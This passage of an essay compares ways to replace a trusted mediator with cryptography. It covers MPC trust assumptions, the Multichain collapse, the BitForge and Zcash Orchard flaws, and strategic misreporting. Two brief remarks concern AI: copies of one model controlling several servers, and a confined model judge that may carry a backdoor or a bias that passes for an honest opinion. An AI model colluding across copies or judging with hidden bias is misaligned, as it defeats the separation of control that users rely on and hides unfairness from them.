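Moltbook wasn't designed to replace a mediator, so this shows only how easily one person can pose as many. Some cryptographic protocols tolerate any number of deviators as long as one player is honest, and they prevent false players from reading an honest player's input. False players can still stop these protocols. They can also distort the underlying game, with or without a mediator, because someone who votes under five names gets five votes.

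Somebody therefore has to decide who may join. A human mediator who knows the clients often does this without much thought. A group without a mediator can charge for each place, but this favours whoever has the most money.

### Servers under one account

When players leave the computation to a few servers, as the Danish farmers did, they have to trust that the servers have different owners and that those owners won't collude.

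Multichain held people's digital coins while they used substitutes on another ledger. A customer later sued, alleging that Multichain's terms had promised MPC nodes "incapable of one-person control". In *Fantom Foundation Ltd v Multichain Foundation Ltd and another*, the judge, Mohamed Faizal (2024), took the facts mainly from the customer because Multichain didn't take part. He awarded about $2.2 million without ruling on the allegations.

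The Block's *Multichain ceases operations as CEO's sister is detained in China* reports that, by Multichain's own account, the servers all depended on the chief executive's personal cloud account. When Chinese police detained him in 2023, the people who normally signed transactions lost their access. On 7 July, somebody moved more than $127 million out of Multichain's wallets. Two days later, the chief executive's sister transferred another $220 million to wallets she controlled. The police then detained her too, and Multichain closed.

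Splitting a key among several machines protects it only if different people control the machines. Otherwise, someone who controls enough of them can recover the key without breaking the cryptography. Users can't tell who controls the machines from the messages the machines send. Even separate owners may not be enough if they all rent from one cloud company or if one government can seize all their machines. The same problem arises if copies of one AI model control the machines.

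NEAR, a ledger project with an MPC network for signing transactions, says several independent organisations run its nodes, and it publishes a list of them. Users can look into the listed organisations, which is better than relying on a promise in the terms of service. NEAR also reports how many operators run their nodes inside Intel's TDX. TDX protects the key shares from the operators, but a successful attack on it could work against all of those nodes.

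### Errors in the software

A security proof covers a protocol as written, but the players run a program, so they must still trust that the program implements the protocol correctly. Many digital wallets, for example, rely on *threshold signatures*, which use MPC to split a signing key so that a certain number of holders must cooperate to sign. In 2023, Fireblocks disclosed a set of flaws, called *BitForge*, that affected more than 15 wallet providers.

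Two of the protocols, GG18 and GG20, lacked a zero-knowledge proof, so an attacker could extract the whole key. In the third, Lindell17, the providers had departed from the published paper, so an attacker could learn part of the key when signing failed. Fireblocks had an interest in the result because it sells rival protocols, which it says are unaffected. But it tested the attacks on widely used open-source code, and SiliconANGLE's *Fireblocks researchers uncover BitForge vulnerability impacting multiple crypto wallets* (2023) reports that Coinbase, Zengo and Binance upgraded their wallets.

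Trail of Bits' *Breaking the shared key in threshold signature schemes* (2024) describes a flaw that lets one participant secretly raise the number of shares needed to rebuild the key. For example, suppose three players use Shamir's scheme to create a joint key, modulo 7, that any two of them should be able to recover. Each shares a number of its own, and they add up the shares. Players 1 and 2 use the lines $4 + 5x$ and $6 + 3x$, but player 3 uses a parabola, $1 + x^2$. The key is 4 + 6 + 1, or 4 modulo 7, and the players' shares of it are 6, 3 and 2.

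The sum is now a parabola too, so two shares no longer determine it. Players 1 and 2 would calculate a key of 2, players 1 and 3 would get 1, and players 2 and 3 would get 5. The players may not find out that their keys disagree until they need the key. The program could have prevented this by checking that everyone used a line.

Zcash later had another serious flaw, unrelated to a ceremony. It was in the Orchard pool, which opened in May 2022 and was the first pool that didn't need a ceremony, according to Blockhead's *Zcash founder discloses critical Orchard forgery flaw fixed by emergency hard fork* (2026). *The Orchard Counterfeiting Vulnerability* (Wilcox, McGee and Hornby, 2026) reports that four years later, Taylor Hornby found a way to create unlimited coins in the pool. BlockSec's *Zcash Orchard Soundness Bug Analysis* (2026) traces the flaw to a single missing condition in the program,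 which checked a multiplication without checking that one of the numbers in it was the right one.

Experts had overlooked this for four years. Hornby found it using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 model, one day after the model's release, and developers fixed it within a week. An attacker with similar tools might have found it first.

Zcash's Orchard pool hides the details of payments, so nobody can prove cryptographically whether anyone has counterfeited coins in it. Wilcox and colleagues think it unlikely, but they don't want users to have to rely on their opinion. They propose moving all the coins to a new pool and counting them as they leave the old one. A mediator built from MPC would have a similar problem, because each player would see only its own recommendation and might not notice if the draw were rigged.

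### Records that somebody may decrypt later

ElGamal encryption is safe only while a certain mathematical problem is hard to solve. In 1994, Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer could solve it, along with the problems behind most other public-key encryption in use at the time. Nobody is known to have built such a computer, but people can record encrypted messages now and decrypt them if one is built.

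In Chicken, it would do no harm if player 2 learned ten years later what player 1 was told, because the game would be over. Signatures and zero-knowledge proofs likewise only have to resist forgery until the players have acted. But a farmer's bids or a company's costs may stay sensitive for years, and the encryption protecting them has to last that long.

In protocols for honest majorities, too few shares reveal nothing, however powerful the computer, but the shares must be sent over private channels. Over the internet, a private channel is usually an encrypted connection. In the four-player draw, any two players together hold all four parts of every value, so someone who recorded the messages to two players and later broke the encryption could work out the whole draw. Players can use newer encryption designed to withstand quantum computers, although cryptographers have had less time to look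 for weaknesses in it. They can also meet beforehand and exchange long random keys in person.

### Honest reports and an agreed function

Even with perfect channels, hardware and software, the protocol would only compute the agreed function of whatever the players report. Abraham and colleagues define MPC by first fixing the functions, and they take each player's private information as given. In practice, somebody has to choose the function, and players may lie about their information.

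Suppose two players are considering building a bridge that costs 10. It is worth 8 to player 1 and 6 to player 2, and each knows only its own value. They agree to build it if their reported values add up to at least 10, and to split the cost in proportion to their reports. If both report honestly, player 1 pays about 5.71 and gains 2.29. If player 1 reports 4 instead, they still build the bridge, but player 1 pays only 4 and gains 4. Player 1 can't be sure the bridge will be built if it reports a value that low, but it will usually gain by understating its value somewhat. An MPC protocol would split the cost exactly as agreed and hide the reports, including the false one.

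The remedy is to compute a different function. The neighbours could agree to build the bridge only if each says it is worth at least 5, and to pay 5 each. Neither can then gain by lying, because the price doesn't depend on the reports. But they wouldn't build a bridge worth 8 to one and 3 to the other, even though its combined value is more than it costs.

The players may also disagree about which rule to use. If both report honestly, player 1 gains 3 from the equal split and 2.29 from the proportional one, while player 2 gains 1 and 1.71. They could choose the rule by another secure computation, but they would first have to agree on the function it computes.

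Some reports can be verified. For example, a bank can sign a statement of a customer's balance, and an MPC protocol can check the signature. The players then have to trust the bank.

In Chicken the players have no private information to report, but they still have to choose an equilibrium. The usual draw gives each of them an expected payoff of 3 1/3. If the mediator instead drew (D, C) half the time and the other two pairs a quarter of the time each, both players would still do best to obey, but player 1 would expect 3.75 and player 2 only 2.75. Cheap talk can implement either draw, but it can't make the players agree on which one to use.

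The players also have to expect each other to follow their recommendations. If player 1 thinks that player 2 will dare regardless, player 1 should chicken out even if told to dare. Cason and Sharma's subjects seem to have disobeyed their recommendations because they didn't expect each other to obey. A mediator whom both players respect might create this expectation, while players who use a protocol would need another source for it, such as custom or law.

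### Whom to trust, and for what

The replacements also differ in how easily the players can detect a breach. A player who quits halfway is easy to notice, but one who copies a secret may leave no trace. For trusted hardware, Forough and colleagues note that attestation is only as useful as the recipient's ability to interpret the claims about the platform and the code. They add that protecting one component, such as a model, doesn't automatically protect the memory services and tools it uses.

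The table assumes the players have agreed on a function and an equilibrium. In every row except the first, they also have to trust whoever wrote the software.

| | Whom the players must trust | For what | Would they notice a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Human mediator** | The mediator and its staff | To draw fairly and keep reports secret | Rarely, unless a secret becomes public |
| **MPC with an honest majority** | Most of the players or server owners, and whoever decides who may join | To follow the protocol and not pool their shares | False shares, usually; pooled shares, no |
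| **Two-party cryptography** | Cryptographers, and whoever made the common parameters, if there are any | To be right about which problems are hard, and to have destroyed the setup secrets | Quitting, at once; broken encryption or a forged proof, probably not |
| **Ledger with deposits** | Those who maintain the ledger, as well as those the underlying MPC protocol depends on | To record claims before the deadline, even if someone offers a bribe | A missed deadline, yes; the reason for it, perhaps not |
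| **TEE** | The manufacturer, and anyone who can get at the machine | To protect the signing keys and not tamper with the hardware | Seldom, because a forged attestation looks genuine |
| **Confined model** | The same people as for a TEE, and whoever trained the model | To have built a model that judges fairly, resists manipulation and has no backdoor | A biased judgement, hardly ever, because it can pass for an honest opinion |
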